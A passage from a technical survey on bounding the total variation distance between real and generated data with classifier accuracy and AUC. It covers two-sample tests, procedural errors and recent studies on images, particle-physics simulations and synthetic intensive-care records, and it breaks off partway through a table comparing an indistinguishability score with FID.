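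The Judge could tell p and q apart accurately even when other distances between them were small. A network of the critic's size could therefore represent a difference that training had not removed. This supports the conjecture of Bai and colleagues that GAN training stops far from the minimum. It also means that a small critic value at the end of a run doesn't show that p and q are close.

Tang took the Judge's success as a sign that p and q hardly overlap. But in 1,024 dimensions, a small shift in every coordinate would be enough for the Judge to succeed, even if both densities are positive everywhere.

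Tang found that the smaller the training set, the farther the generated distribution ended up from it. This is surprising, since a small set should be easier to copy. Tang attributes the result to the discriminator memorising a small set and rejecting everything else, which leaves the generator with little useful feedback. This explanation fits what Karras and colleagues observed on small sets of faces.

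Tang's experiments don't compare the Judge with the best possible classifier. In particle physics, *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024) introduced such a comparison for jet tagging, the task of identifying the kind of particle that started a jet (a spray of particles from a high-energy collision). The physicists trained generative models with computable densities on simulated jets, then drew new jets from those models. For the new jets, they could calculate the exact density ratio, which gives the best classifier, and compare trained classifiers with it.

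How close trained classifiers come to the optimum depends on the generative model. With GPT-type models, which build a jet piece by piece, the gap between the best trained classifiers and the optimum seemed enormous. *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) repeated the comparison with a flow-matching model, which gradually turns noise into jets. With that model, the trained classifier's ROC curve was within a factor of two of the optimum. *The fundamental limit of jet tagging* (2026) extended the GPT-type benchmark to more kinds of jet to test how the gap depends on a jet's structure.

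A trained classifier may have twice the false alarm rate of the best possible one and still be almost as accurate. For example, if the best classifier catches 80% of one kind of jet with 1% false alarms, and the trained one catches 80% with 2%, their accuracies on equal numbers of both kinds are 89.5% and 89%. The same error matters much more when estimating the density ratio of rare jets.

The disagreement between the two kinds of model is unresolved. GPT-type models may leave faint regularities in their jets that the exact densities reveal but a trained classifier misses, like those in the pseudorandom strings of Chen, Li and colleagues. If so, how close a classifier comes to the optimum depends as much on the pair of distributions as on the classifier, and a good result on jets would not carry over to photographs.

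### Directions, rankings and absolute distances

The evidence that trained critics come near the optimum is strongest for directions. With a gradient penalty and enough steps, the cosine was at least 0.92 on all four image pairs. There is also some evidence that critics rank distances correctly. The gradient-penalty estimates put the three pairs of Mallasto and colleagues in the right order, and among the pairs of Korotin and colleagues they swapped only the two whose true distances were almost equal. But the other distances in these tests were far apart, so neither test shows that a critic can rank two versions of a generator that differ by a few percent. Trends within a run are less certain, because the loss fell as samples improved on the bedrooms but not on the faces.

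Critics' estimates of absolute distance can be far off. Estimates from the same kind of critic were ten times too small in one test and nearly four times too large in another, depending on how long it trained and how the researchers corrected for its slope. A discriminator's running loss can also mislead because the discriminator may have memorised training samples. Testing a fresh classifier on new samples is safer because its accuracy is a valid lower bound on the best possible accuracy. The results for flow-matching jets suggest that this bound can sometimes be nearly tight.

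It is unclear whether a critic's directions are still good at the pace of real GAN training. The funnel construction, which keeps the spoiled pictures fixed, could settle this with one change. The spoiled pictures would move towards the good ones in small steps, as if a generator were improving, and the critic would train for five steps after each move. The exact distance and the correct direction would be known at every stage. Running the experiment once with unlimited pictures and once with a fixed set of 50,000 would separate the two main causes of error. If the cosine fell in both runs, the critic would need more steps, whereas a fall only with the fixed set would mean that memorisation was the cause.

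For ordinary discriminators, the equivalent is to use invertible networks as both the source of the real data and the generator. Both densities are then computable, so one could estimate the best achievable accuracy throughout training and compare it with the accuracy of the discriminator trained alongside the generator and that of a freshly trained classifier.

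## What a measured accuracy proves about the distance

A freshly trained classifier's accuracy on held-out samples gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between the real distribution p and the generated distribution q, but no upper bound. The lower bound has to allow for sampling error because the test set is finite.

### The test and its power

The classifier two-sample test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab trains a new classifier on part of the labelled samples and measures its accuracy on the rest. It then computes the p-value, the probability of an accuracy at least this high if p and q were equal. The test rejects equality if the p-value is below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%.

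If p and q are equal, any classifier, however badly trained, labels each test sample correctly with probability ½. The number of correct labels among N test samples then follows a binomial distribution, and for large N the accuracy is approximately normal with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√N). A poor classifier therefore doesn't cause extra false alarms.

A poor classifier does lower the test's power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε. Its measured accuracy is then centred on ½ + ε, with a standard deviation of √((¼ − ε²)/N). At the 5% level, the test rejects equality if the accuracy exceeds ½ + 1.645/(2√N), and the probability of this is

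power ≈ Φ((ε√N − 1.645/2) / √(¼ − ε²))

With 1,000 test samples, the power is 81% if the true accuracy is 54%, but only 16% if it is 51%. Reaching 80% power takes about 960 test samples at 54% accuracy and about 15,500 at 51%.

The formula also implies a trade-off, since training on more samples usually raises ε but leaves fewer for testing. A flexible classifier can find subtler differences than a simple one but needs more training data.

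The test can work well with a small network. Lopez-Paz and Oquab used one hidden layer of 20 units to compare conference articles on different subjects, with 138 to 394 test samples. At the 1% significance level, the test had a power of 1.00 for all five pairs of subjects, while every competing kernel test had lower power on at least one pair. When both samples came from the same subject, it falsely detected a difference in 0.2% of trials.

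### What 540 correct answers out of 1,000 prove

Suppose a classifier is tested on 500 real and 500 generated held-out samples and labels 540 of the 1,000 correctly. If p and q were equal, the standard error of the accuracy would be 1.6 percentage points. The measured 54% is 2.5 standard errors above chance, with a p-value of about 0.006, so p and q almost certainly differ. Finding a lower limit on TV takes three more steps.

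1. The standard error at the measured accuracy is √(0.54 × 0.46/1,000), which is also about 1.6 points.
2. Subtracting 1.645 standard errors from 54% gives 51.4%. This is the one-sided 95% lower limit on the classifier's true accuracy.
3. The best achievable accuracy a* is at least as high, and TV is 2a* − 1, so TV is at least about 0.03.

The value 2 × 0.54 − 1 = 0.08 estimates only the part of the total variation distance that this classifier detects. With 95% confidence, the full distance is at least about 0.03, and the data are compatible with any value from there up to 1.

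Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, give a version of this limit that also works for unequal class sizes. Let A be the share of m real test samples that the classifier labels correctly, and B the share of n generated ones. For large samples, with 95% confidence,

TV ≥ A + B − 1 − 1.645 · √(A(1 − A)/m + B(1 − B)/n)

For example, suppose the classifier correctly labels 95% of 900 real test samples and 15% of 100 generated ones. Its overall accuracy is 87%, which is worse than the 90% it would get by calling everything real, so the overall accuracy gives no evidence that the distributions differ. But A + B − 1 is 0.10, and after subtracting the margin, TV is at least 0.04.

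A test can also miss a difference because it uses the usual cutoff, a predicted probability of ½. In an example from Michel and Näf, p is a normal distribution in 12 dimensions, and q is the same except that 1% of its samples come from a cluster about 4.2 standard deviations away, so TV is slightly below 0.01. They tested a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 10,000 samples from each distribution. With the cutoff at ½, it classified 9,971 of the 20,000 samples correctly, and the p-value was 0.65. With the cutoff at 0.7, it labelled only 88 samples "generated", 75 of them correctly, and the p-value fell to 0.0009.

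The accuracy at the higher cutoff was still only 50.3%. That was enough to show that the distributions differ, because the forest now gave nearly all the uninformative samples the same label, so they added little noise to the comparison. The formula above gives a total variation distance of at least 0.0047, about half the true value.

This calculation is valid only if the experimenter chose 0.7 before seeing the test results. Michel and Näf also derive a limit that searches all cutoffs and uses a wider margin to account for the search. In this example, that limit was positive, while the limit with the cutoff at ½ was zero.

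### The same pictures, two accuracies

Lopez-Paz and Oquab applied their test to DCGANs of several sizes, trained on bedrooms and faces for between 1 and 200 passes through the data. Classifiers given raw pixels had nearly perfect accuracy for every generator, including those whose pictures looked good. The generators left a faint checkerboard pattern that the classifiers could use. These results are excellent evidence that p and q differ, but they can't rank the generators.

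Lopez-Paz and Oquab therefore ran the test on features extracted from each picture by a ResNet, a network already trained on ordinary photographs. They used a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a sample by a vote among the most similar training samples. The table shows three of the bedroom generators.

| Generator | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Neural network accuracy | TV at least, from the better classifier |
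|---|---|---|---|
| Best by nearest neighbours | 67.0% | 98.3% | 0.97 |
| Best by neural network | 74.8% | 94.9% | 0.90 |
| Same size as the first, after one pass | 97.8% | 100% | about 1 |

The last column does not account for sampling error. For the first generator, the nearest-neighbour test alone gives a lower bound of 0.34 on TV, which is correct but far too low.

The classifiers also rank the first two generators differently. The first generator's TV from the real data is between 0.97 and 1, and the second's is between 0.90 and 1, so either could be closer. A ranking by classifier accuracy therefore depends on what that classifier detects in those features. When a classifier reaches 100% accuracy on several generators, Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest limiting its weights or recording how quickly its accuracy rises during training.

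They also propose checking for memorisation by running the test once against the generator's training pictures and once against new real pictures. A generator that has learned the distribution should get similar results both times, whereas one that copies its training set will look better against that set.

The survey *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes a variant that gives each sample the label of its nearest neighbour among the other samples. If the generator copies every training picture once, each real picture's nearest neighbour is its copy and vice versa, so the accuracy drops to 0%. In this variant, a score far below 50% is therefore a warning of copying, not a sign of a very good generator.

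### Why an accuracy near chance proves so little

An accuracy of 50% may mean that p and q are equal, but a classifier of the wrong form or one with too little training data can produce the same result. The effect of too little data is easy to calculate for two normal distributions in d dimensions, equally spread in every direction, whose means are δ standard deviations apart. Fisher's linear discriminant cuts halfway between the two sample averages. With m training samples of each kind, its accuracy is approximately

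Φ((δ/2) / √(1 + 2d/(mδ²)))

according to a formula that Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, take from earlier work. For δ = 1 and 10,000 dimensions, the best achievable accuracy is 69% and TV is 0.38.

| Training samples of each kind | Accuracy | Lower bound on TV |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.4% | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 61.4% | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 69.0% | 0.38 |

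The classifier has the right form in every row, and the bounds assume its accuracy is known exactly. With 100 training samples of each kind, its measured accuracy on 1,000 test samples would usually not differ significantly from chance.

Without assumptions about p and q, no procedure can turn a finite sample into an upper limit on TV. Suppose a procedure takes 10,000 samples from each distribution and reports an upper limit that is correct 95% of the time, whatever p and q are. Let p be continuous, and consider a generator that picks each output at random from a fixed list of a trillion samples drawn from p.

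1. TV is 1, because the list has probability 0 under p and probability 1 under q. A correct upper limit must therefore be 1, and the procedure must report 1 at least 95% of the time.
2. The 10,000 generated samples contain no repeats with a probability of about 99.995%. Without repeats, they are just like 10,000 fresh samples from p, if the list itself was drawn at random.
3. The procedure therefore reports nearly the same results for this generator as for a perfect one. So it must also report 1 about 95% of the time when q equals p.

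A procedure that almost always returns the maximum is useless. The argument doesn't rely on classifiers, so it applies to every method that uses only samples.

With assumptions about p and q, it is possible to estimate TV itself. In *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024) use the fact that the lower bound 2a − 1 is below TV by exactly 2(a* − a), where a* is the best possible accuracy. If p and q are both normal distributions, the best boundary is a quadratic curve, so a classifier that uses all squares and products of the coordinates can represent it. In one dimension, they prove that the gap shrinks roughly as n^(−2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the number of samples, so eight times as many samples cut it to about a quarter. The gap is also smaller when the distributions are farther apart, because fewer samples fall where the two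 densities are almost equal.

The theorem gives a rate with an unknown constant, so it doesn't supply an upper limit for any particular experiment. It also concerns the classifier's true accuracy, and measuring that accuracy on a test set adds an error that shrinks only like 1/√N. For pictures of 784 pixels, the quadratic classifier would have 308,505 coefficients, so it is practical only when each picture is described by far fewer numbers.

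Tao and colleagues also suggest, as an intuition, that the generated data are similar to the real data if no classifier gives a large lower bound. This is reasonable for the normal distributions in their theorem, but the pseudorandom generators of the third view show that it fails in general.

### The price of testing through accuracy

A statistician can test whether two normal distributions with the same known covariance differ by comparing their sample means directly, without using a classifier. Ramdas and colleagues asked how much power the statistician loses by instead training Fisher's discriminant on half of the data and testing its accuracy on the other half.

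The accuracy test is rate-optimal. If δ stays fixed as the dimension d grows, the number of samples only has to grow somewhat faster than √d, and no test can do better. Learning an accurate boundary takes a number of samples proportional to d. The test needs fewer samples because its classifier only has to be slightly better than chance, with enough test samples to confirm it.

The loss is in the constant. With n samples of each kind and a difference that is small for the dimension, the best possible worst-case power at the 5% level is

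Φ(nδ²/√(8d) − 1.645)

For the accuracy test, Ramdas and colleagues get the same expression with √(16πd) in place of √(8d), which would mean it needs 2.5 times as many samples. But their calculation uses the variance of an accuracy measured on n/2 test samples, although the test part contains n/2 of each kind, or n in total. With the correct variance, the denominator is √(8πd), and the accuracy test needs √π (about 1.8) times as many samples. That increase is tolerable when a generator can supply unlimited samples, but it is a serious drawback when real data are scarce.

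Some of the loss comes from reducing each prediction to a yes or no. In *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability*, Cai, Goggin and Jiang (2019) keep the probabilities and average the log odds, log(D/(1 − D)), over the real samples, with a correction for unequal sample sizes. If D were the optimal discriminator, this would be the average log density ratio, which the most powerful test uses. They find the p-value by shuffling the labels many times and recomputing the statistic each time.

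In simulations by Cai and colleagues, with 100 samples from each distribution in 100 dimensions, tests based on accuracy had less power than tests based on the same classifiers' probabilities. A random forest worked best when the means differed in a single coordinate, and a support vector machine worked best when they differed slightly in all of them. The proof that the probability-based test is asymptotically the most powerful assumes that the estimated probabilities converge uniformly to the true ones, a condition that Cai and colleagues call somewhat strong and artificial.

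*Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) shows that a test on a linear discriminant's predicted probabilities has the same asymptotic power against small differences as Hotelling's test, the classical comparison of means. Accuracy tests with the same discriminant had less power in simulations.

Kernel tests such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) don't require training a classifier. According to *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, a classifier is preferable if it captures the difference better than the chosen kernel does, though MMD's faster convergence can outweigh this. But rejecting equality with any of these more powerful tests proves only that TV is above zero, whereas accuracy converts directly into a lower bound on the distance.

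### From AUC to total variation

AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random real sample above a random generated one. It also gives a lower bound on the distance, but by a different formula. For any threshold on the score, let u be the share of generated samples above it and r the share of real ones. The ROC curve plots r against u as the threshold moves, and AUC is the area under it.

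The difference r − u can't exceed TV, because it is a difference between the probabilities of one event. Nor can r exceed 1. So the curve lies on or below the line u + TV until that line reaches 1, at u = 1 − TV, and on or below 1 after that. Adding the areas under the two parts gives

AUC ≤ (1 − TV)²/2 + TV(1 − TV) + TV = ½ + TV − TV²/2

The right-hand side equals 1 − (1 − TV)²/2. Solving for TV gives

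TV ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC))

The three pairs of distributions from earlier sections show how tight this bound is. Each pair has a best accuracy of 65% and a TV of 0.3.

| Pair | Best AUC | Minimum TV from AUC | 2·AUC − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: equally confident about every picture | 0.650 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Graded: cat, dog and horse | 0.695 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| All-or-nothing: certain or guessing | 0.755 | 0.30 | 0.51 |

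The last column shows the result of a common mistake, which is to treat AUC like accuracy and compute 2·AUC − 1. For two of the pairs, this value exceeds the true TV of 0.3, so it isn't a lower bound on TV.

In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) quote a simpler relation, in which the best AUC exceeds ½ by between a quarter and a half of the "total variation distance". This is correct only if that distance is ∫ |p − q|, twice the TV defined here. If it were TV, the graded pair would violate the relation, since its best AUC exceeds ½ by 0.195, more than half its TV of 0.3. In terms of TV, the best AUC exceeds ½ by between TV/2 and TV.

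AUC is often better than accuracy at detecting a difference but not at bounding it. For two bell curves that can be told apart with at most 54% accuracy, the best AUC is 0.556. With 500 test samples of each kind, that AUC is 3.1 standard errors above chance, compared with 2.5 for the accuracy. Yet the 95% lower limit on TV is 0.027 from AUC and 0.028 from accuracy. The conversion from AUC has to allow for the case where some samples can be identified with certainty and the rest not at all, and this cancels the gain in precision.

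### Recent tests that allow small differences

With enough data and a flexible classifier, a test of exact equality will reject almost any generator, since none is perfect. Chen and Lei, who evaluate classifiers that output probabilities, instead test whether the difference exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. They draw artificial labels from those probabilities, then train a second classifier, the distinguisher, to tell the artificial labels from the real ones given the same inputs. They measure the difference by how far the distinguisher's AUC exceeds ½.

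The user can adapt the test to the data by picking a suitable distinguisher, such as one that looks for a few important features among thousands. To avoid setting half of the data aside, Chen and Lei use cross-fitting. They divide the data into several parts, score each part with a distinguisher trained on the others, and combine the scores, so every sample is used for both training and testing. The scores are no longer independent, so the theory requires the distinguisher to be stable, meaning that replacing one training sample barely changes it.

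Other comparisons have to hold a variable constant, such as the patient's age when the samples are medical images. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (Lee, Cha and Kim, 2026) proves that this is harder. If the variable is continuous, any test whose false alarm rate is at most 5% for every pair of distributions has at most a 5% chance of detecting any real difference. Intuitively, no two patients have exactly the same age, so without further assumptions no two images can be compared at the same age.

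The problem is solvable if the distributions change smoothly with age. One method that Lee and colleagues propose reweights one sample by an estimated density ratio so that its age distribution matches the other's, then runs an ordinary classifier test. The conclusion depends on the quality of the estimated ratio as well as on the classifier.

### Errors of procedure

The lower limit on TV is valid only if the test samples are independent of each other and of everything used to build the classifier. Suppose p and q are equal, but 8% of the test samples have near-duplicates in the training part. A classifier that memorizes those and guesses on the rest will be right 8% + 46% = 54% of the time, which matches the 540 correct answers in the earlier example even though p and q are equal. Assigning pictures to the training and test parts one at a time creates such near-duplicates whenever the data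 contain several crops of one photograph or several frames of one video. Splitting by photograph or by video prevents this.

Related samples also make the standard error too small, even if no group of them is split between the training and test sets. If 1,000 test frames come from 100 videos, and the classifier labels all ten frames of a video alike, the test has only 100 independent answers. The standard error is then 5 points instead of 1.6, so an accuracy of 54% is within one standard error of chance.

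Unequal class sizes cause problems in training as well as in testing. A classifier trained on nine real samples for every generated one may call everything real. The formula with A and B correctly shows that this classifier proves nothing about the distance, but a lower cutoff for labeling a sample generated, or a balanced training set, might have revealed a difference.

The last error is to train several classifiers and report the one with the best test accuracy. If p and q are equal and the classifiers' errors are independent, the best of ten will pass a 5% test 40% of the time. To correct for this, each classifier can be tested at 0.5%, which means subtracting 2.58 standard errors instead of 1.645. If the 540 correct answers came from the best of ten classifiers, the lower limit on accuracy would be 49.9%, too low to prove that TV is above zero. Choosing among the ten by cross-validation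 within the training part, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab allow, makes the correction unnecessary, because the test part is then used only once.

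## How well classifiers separate real from generated data in 2026

Newly trained classifiers still separate most generated data from real data with high accuracy. The broadest recent evidence on images comes from Rafi and colleagues, who in October 2026 measured how much of each image they had to discard before a classifier could no longer separate real images from generated ones.

### Degrading the pictures until classifiers fail

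A generator might leave a faint checkerboard pattern in its pictures but get everything else right. Rafi and colleagues tried to remove such traces by degrading real and generated pictures in the same way, for example by blurring or shrinking them. They trained classifiers from scratch after each degradation.

Degrading pictures cannot raise the total variation distance (TV) between real and generated pictures. A rule that labels degraded pictures can also label the originals once they are degraded in the same way. The accuracy on degraded pictures is therefore also a lower bound on a*, the best achievable accuracy on the originals.

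The experiments used four collections of real images:

- MNIST, 28-pixel handwritten digits, against a GAN that generates a requested digit.
- CelebA, 64-pixel faces, against a DCGAN trained for 10 passes through the data.
- FFHQ, 256-pixel faces, against StyleGAN2, a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct pictures) and a latent diffusion model.
- GenImage, ImageNet photographs against pictures from Midjourney, Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, all of which generate images from text.

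On MNIST, one classifier still separated real from generated digits with 80% accuracy after the images were blurred with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. Accuracy fell to between 50% and 55% only when the digits were almost unreadable. Rafi and colleagues report inconsistent results for digits reduced to 5 by 5 pixels, giving an accuracy of two thirds but also listing this reduction among the near-chance cases. When they trained the same networks to separate two random halves of the real digits, accuracy stayed near 50%, as expected.

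On CelebA, the best classifier was 90.5% accurate on faces reduced to 4 by 4 pixels, 68.9% at 2 by 2 and 54.1% on a single pixel. Another test compressed each face from 12,288 numbers to 50, and accuracy was still about 90%.

The FFHQ results cover the most kinds of degradation. Each figure is the test accuracy of the best of several classifiers.

| What the classifier receives | StyleGAN2 | Variational autoencoder | Latent diffusion |
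|---|---|---|---|
| Face shrunk to 64×64 | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Face shrunk to 16×16 | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Face shrunk to 4×4 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Face shrunk to 1×1 | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Central 4×4 pixels, cut out | 96.3% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Outlines only | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Map of facial regions | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |

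Reducing the pictures to fewer pixels made the classifiers much less accurate on StyleGAN2 faces, but they still did better than chance. They reached 58.4% at 4 by 4 pixels, which Rafi and colleagues give as an example of classifiers failing. Even the 52.6% for a single pixel is about 8.7 standard errors above 50%, since the test set had 28,000 pictures.

A classifier separated real faces from StyleGAN2 faces with 96.3% accuracy when given sixteen neighbouring pixels from the middle of each image, and with 58.4% accuracy when given the whole face shrunk to sixteen pixels. Cropping preserves fine texture but shrinking removes it, so much of the detectable difference must be in that texture.

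The region maps and landmarks are meant to test larger features, such as the shape of a face. But other neural networks extracted them from the pictures, and a texture error in a picture could distort their output. So an accuracy of 76% on the maps doesn't prove that StyleGAN2 gets the shapes wrong.

These tests also rank the generators differently. The diffusion model's faces were the hardest to detect at 16 by 16 pixels and the easiest to detect from outlines alone.

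### Barely visible changes are enough for high accuracy

Rafi and colleagues concluded that generated images are "much more different from real than we are used to think". This is hard to infer from accuracy, because in one of their control experiments, a classifier trained to separate real MNIST digits from very slightly changed copies was more than 90% accurate for every type of change. The changes included a blur of 0.3 pixels, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a reduction from 256 grey levels to 64.

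This control shows, as intended, that the classifiers can find subtle differences. But the noise example also shows that a very small difference can produce a high accuracy. One grey level is 1/255, or about 0.0039. After rounding to whole grey levels, noise this weak changes a pixel only if it exceeds half a level, which happens at most 1.4% of the time. On average, no more than about 11 of the 784 pixels change, each by one grey level.

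Pairing every digit with its own noisy copy gives a transport plan, so the Wasserstein distance is at most √11.2/255, or about 0.013. The largest possible distance between two such pictures is 28. Yet 90% accuracy means the total variation distance is at least 0.8. The classifier probably succeeds because a digit's background is pure black, so a stray pixel one level brighter reveals the noise.

The degradations were supposed to answer this objection, since a trivial difference shouldn't survive heavy damage. But blurring is a weak test because it reduces the contrast of fine detail without fully erasing it. On a 64-pixel picture, a pattern with one wave across it keeps about 1% of its contrast after a blur of 30 pixels. Nobody could see the remaining pattern, but a network can amplify it if the values aren't rounded.

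The CelebA results also show that some of the classifiers were far from optimal. One network had an accuracy of 91.7% after a blur of 10 pixels and 96.2% after a blur of 30. Apart from edge effects and rounding, the stronger blur is the weaker one followed by more blurring, so it can't raise the best achievable accuracy, and the classifier for the 10-pixel blur must have missed some differences between the real and generated images.

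Adding noise is a better test, because a classifier's accuracy on data with noise of a known strength sets a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance between the real and generated data. Rafi and colleagues list noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 among the degradations that left generated MNIST digits detectable. If accuracy at that noise level was 60%, the distance between real and generated digits is at least 0.25, about 19 times the maximum distance for the faint noise in the control. Reporting such bounds for every dataset would support a claim about the size of the difference much better than reporting accuracy alone.

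Accuracy stayed high in the experiments after many different degradations, so a single checkerboard pattern is unlikely to explain all of it. It is unknown how far this applies to current generators, because all the ones tested date from 2023 or earlier.

### File formats, resizing and the choice of photographs

A classifier can also succeed because the two sets of pictures were prepared differently. In GenImage, the real photographs are JPEG files, typically about 500 by 375 pixels. The generated pictures are uncompressed and measure 512 by 512 pixels, or 1,024 by 1,024 for Midjourney. Rafi and colleagues cropped the photographs to squares, shrank all the pictures to 256 by 256 pixels and saved them in the lossless PNG format.

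This makes the files look alike but doesn't remove traces of earlier processing. JPEG compression works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and saving the result as a PNG keeps any visible block edges. Resizing also shrank a typical photograph by a factor of about 1.5 and the generated pictures by 2 or 4, which affects sharpness. A classifier could use either trace to separate the two sets even if the generators were perfect.

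| What the classifier receives | Wukong | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture shrunk to 16×16 | 90.9% | 91.1% | 89.7% | 78.4% |
| Picture shrunk to 4×4 | 81.1% | 80.9% | 80.2% | 69.1% |
| Picture shrunk to 1×1 | 66.7% | 68.6% | 67.8% | 58.7% |
| Central 16×16 pixels, cut out | 97.5% | 76.1% | 75.6% | 93.2% |
| Very strong JPEG compression | 92.6% | 75.9% | 91.1% | 84.3% |

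Compression and resizing can't easily explain the third row, where the classifier receives only one colour. A more likely cause is the choice of pictures. The generators received the names of ImageNet's categories as prompts, but no instruction to imitate its photographs. If they tend to produce brighter scenes or centred subjects, a classifier can use that difference. The accuracy then correctly shows that p and q differ, but this isn't a fault in the generators, because q was never supposed to match p.

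File history may matter more in the fourth row, where fine texture survives. The two versions of Stable Diffusion are suspiciously far apart after strong compression, at 75.9% and 91.1%. Each figure comes from a single small network, so one training run may have gone badly.

Rafi and colleagues describe a control for GenImage that separates two random halves of the real photographs. This control can't detect whether a classifier relies on file differences between real and generated pictures, because both halves have the same file history. A better control would be to save the generated pictures as JPEGs of typical size and quality before processing them. If accuracy then fell sharply, much of the original signal came from the file differences.

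The problem is smaller for FFHQ, because the generators learned from the same collection of faces. But if the real test faces had been resized with a different filter from the training faces, that difference alone could make them easy to separate from generated faces.

### Checking simulators in particle physics

Particle physicists have a stronger reason to find such errors, because generated data can enter their measurements. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (Diefenbacher, Palacios Schweitzer and Kasieczka, 2026) explains that conventional simulations of particle collisions will soon need more computing power than physicists have. Many groups therefore train generators to imitate the slowest steps, especially a detector's response to particles. Researchers first used GANs for this, but diffusion and flow-matching models now imitate the simulations best.

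Testing is easier here than with photographs because the conventional simulator defines p and can supply new samples from it, prepared exactly like the generated ones. However, Diefenbacher and colleagues point out that a generator has no built-in check for what it has failed to learn.

A classifier's AUC summarises in one number how well it separates real from generated data. Its output D also gives each generated event a density-ratio weight, D/(1 − D), which can serve as a second check.

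The weights can reveal errors that barely change the overall score. Suppose one event in 1,000 is of a rare type, and the generator produces that type half as often as it should. The total variation distance (TV) is 0.0005, and the best achievable accuracy is 50.025%. But the correct weight for the rare events is 2, and without it, a physicist who counts those events will get half the true number.

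Physicists then check the weights with a closure test, in which they apply the weights to new generated events and see whether quantities such as total energy match the conventional simulation. They can also train a second classifier to separate the weighted events from the simulated ones. Its AUC should be close to 0.5 if the weights are right. This check is weaker if both classifiers have the same architecture, because they may miss the same errors.

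Diefenbacher and colleagues also ask when a generator can usefully produce more events than it learned from. The size of the test set limits how well anyone can check this. With 100,000 real and 100,000 generated test events, a test based on accuracy will more often than not miss a total variation distance (TV) of 0.003, even with the best possible classifier. An error of that size in the frequency of a common event type is nearly 20 times the statistical error from 10 million generated events. Generating more events would reduce the statistical error but would not correct the error in the frequency.

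### Synthetic records of intensive-care patients

In *ICare-DT*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to check medical data. ICare-DT is a digital twin, a model of an individual patient that updates its forecasts every hour. To test whether methods can predict a patient's response to treatment, the researchers needed records in which the true response is known, so they added simulated treatment effects to 12 of the 161 variables, such as heart rate, in real intensive-care records.

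The classifier, a logistic regression, had to separate these altered records from the originals. Its inputs were four numbers for each variable: the average, the spread, the share of missing values, and how closely each value followed the previous one. Before running the test, Li and colleagues set the pass mark at an AUC of 0.75 or lower.

| Version of the altered records | AUC | TV at least |
|---|---|---|
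| No corrections | 0.963 | 0.73 |
| Both corrections, 3,000 patients | 0.641 | 0.15 |
| Both corrections, all 200,825 stays | 0.572 | 0.07 |
| Pass mark | 0.75 | 0.29 |

The last column uses the bound from the preceding section, which holds for any distributions, and ignores sampling error.

The first version of the altered records failed mainly because of how it recorded values. Hospitals measure creatinine, a marker of kidney function, only occasionally, so the real records repeat the previous value in 97% of hours, while the altered records had a new value every hour. One correction recorded a new value only when the real record changed, and the other restored missing treatment data. Neither was enough by itself. The simulated treatment effects were the same in every version, so most of the original AUC came from differences in record-keeping. File history might have a similar effect in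 GenImage.

Passing the test is weak evidence that the records are similar. At the pass mark, the total variation distance (TV) between the summaries is at least 0.29 and could be as high as 1. On the 3,000-patient sample, a more flexible classifier had an AUC of 0.735, compared with 0.641 for the official test. The higher AUC raises the lower bound on TV from 0.15 to 0.27.

Li and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, their logistic regression can't separate real from synthetic data if every input has the same average in both. For example, suppose real patients' average heart rates range from 60 to 110 with a mean of 85, while every synthetic patient averages 85. The regression can't use this difference, although a simple rule that flags averages between 84 and 86 would catch nearly all the synthetic patients.

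In a later check on shorter records, the test missed a 15-beat-per-minute increase applied to every patient's heart rate, partly because its pass mark is lenient. If patients' average heart rates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of about 15, the best AUC from that average alone is 0.76, barely above the mark. A test with hundreds of other inputs and only 400 patients can easily have a lower AUC.

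### An indistinguishability score and the Fréchet Inception Distance

Another study from November 2026 turns accuracy into a score for ranking generators. Simionescu and Costa (2026), in *Beyond Realism*, define indistinguishability as

1 − 2|a − 0.5|

where a is the classifier's accuracy with both classes weighted equally. The score is 1 at chance and 0 at perfect separation. For an accuracy above 50%, it is twice the error rate. With the best possible classifier it would equal 1 − TV, the overlap between the distributions. A weaker classifier makes the generator look better than it is.

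Simionescu and Costa compared each generator's output with the pictures it had trained on, so copying those pictures should improve the score. In most of their experiments with artificial data, it did. They also measured how much the generated data helped to train another model, and that benefit fell as the share of copies grew.

The same study reports the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), so the two measures can be compared directly. FID runs each picture through a trained network, which turns it into a list of features, and compares the means μ and covariances Σ of the features:

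FID = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖² + tr(Σ_p + Σ_q − 2(Σ_p Σ_q)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the squared Wasserstein distance between two bell curves fitted to the features, using squared travel distances. Lower is better. On CIFAR-10, the two measures gave these results for seven of the nine generators:

| Generator | Indistinguishability | Implied accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
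| DCGAN | 0.45 | 77.5% | 21.62 |
| DDPM, a diffusion model | 0.43 | 78.5% | 6.67 |
| UNet-CFG, a diffusion model | 0.41 | 79.5% | 9.62 |
| Transformer2D, a diffusion model | 0.40 | 80% | 20.13 |
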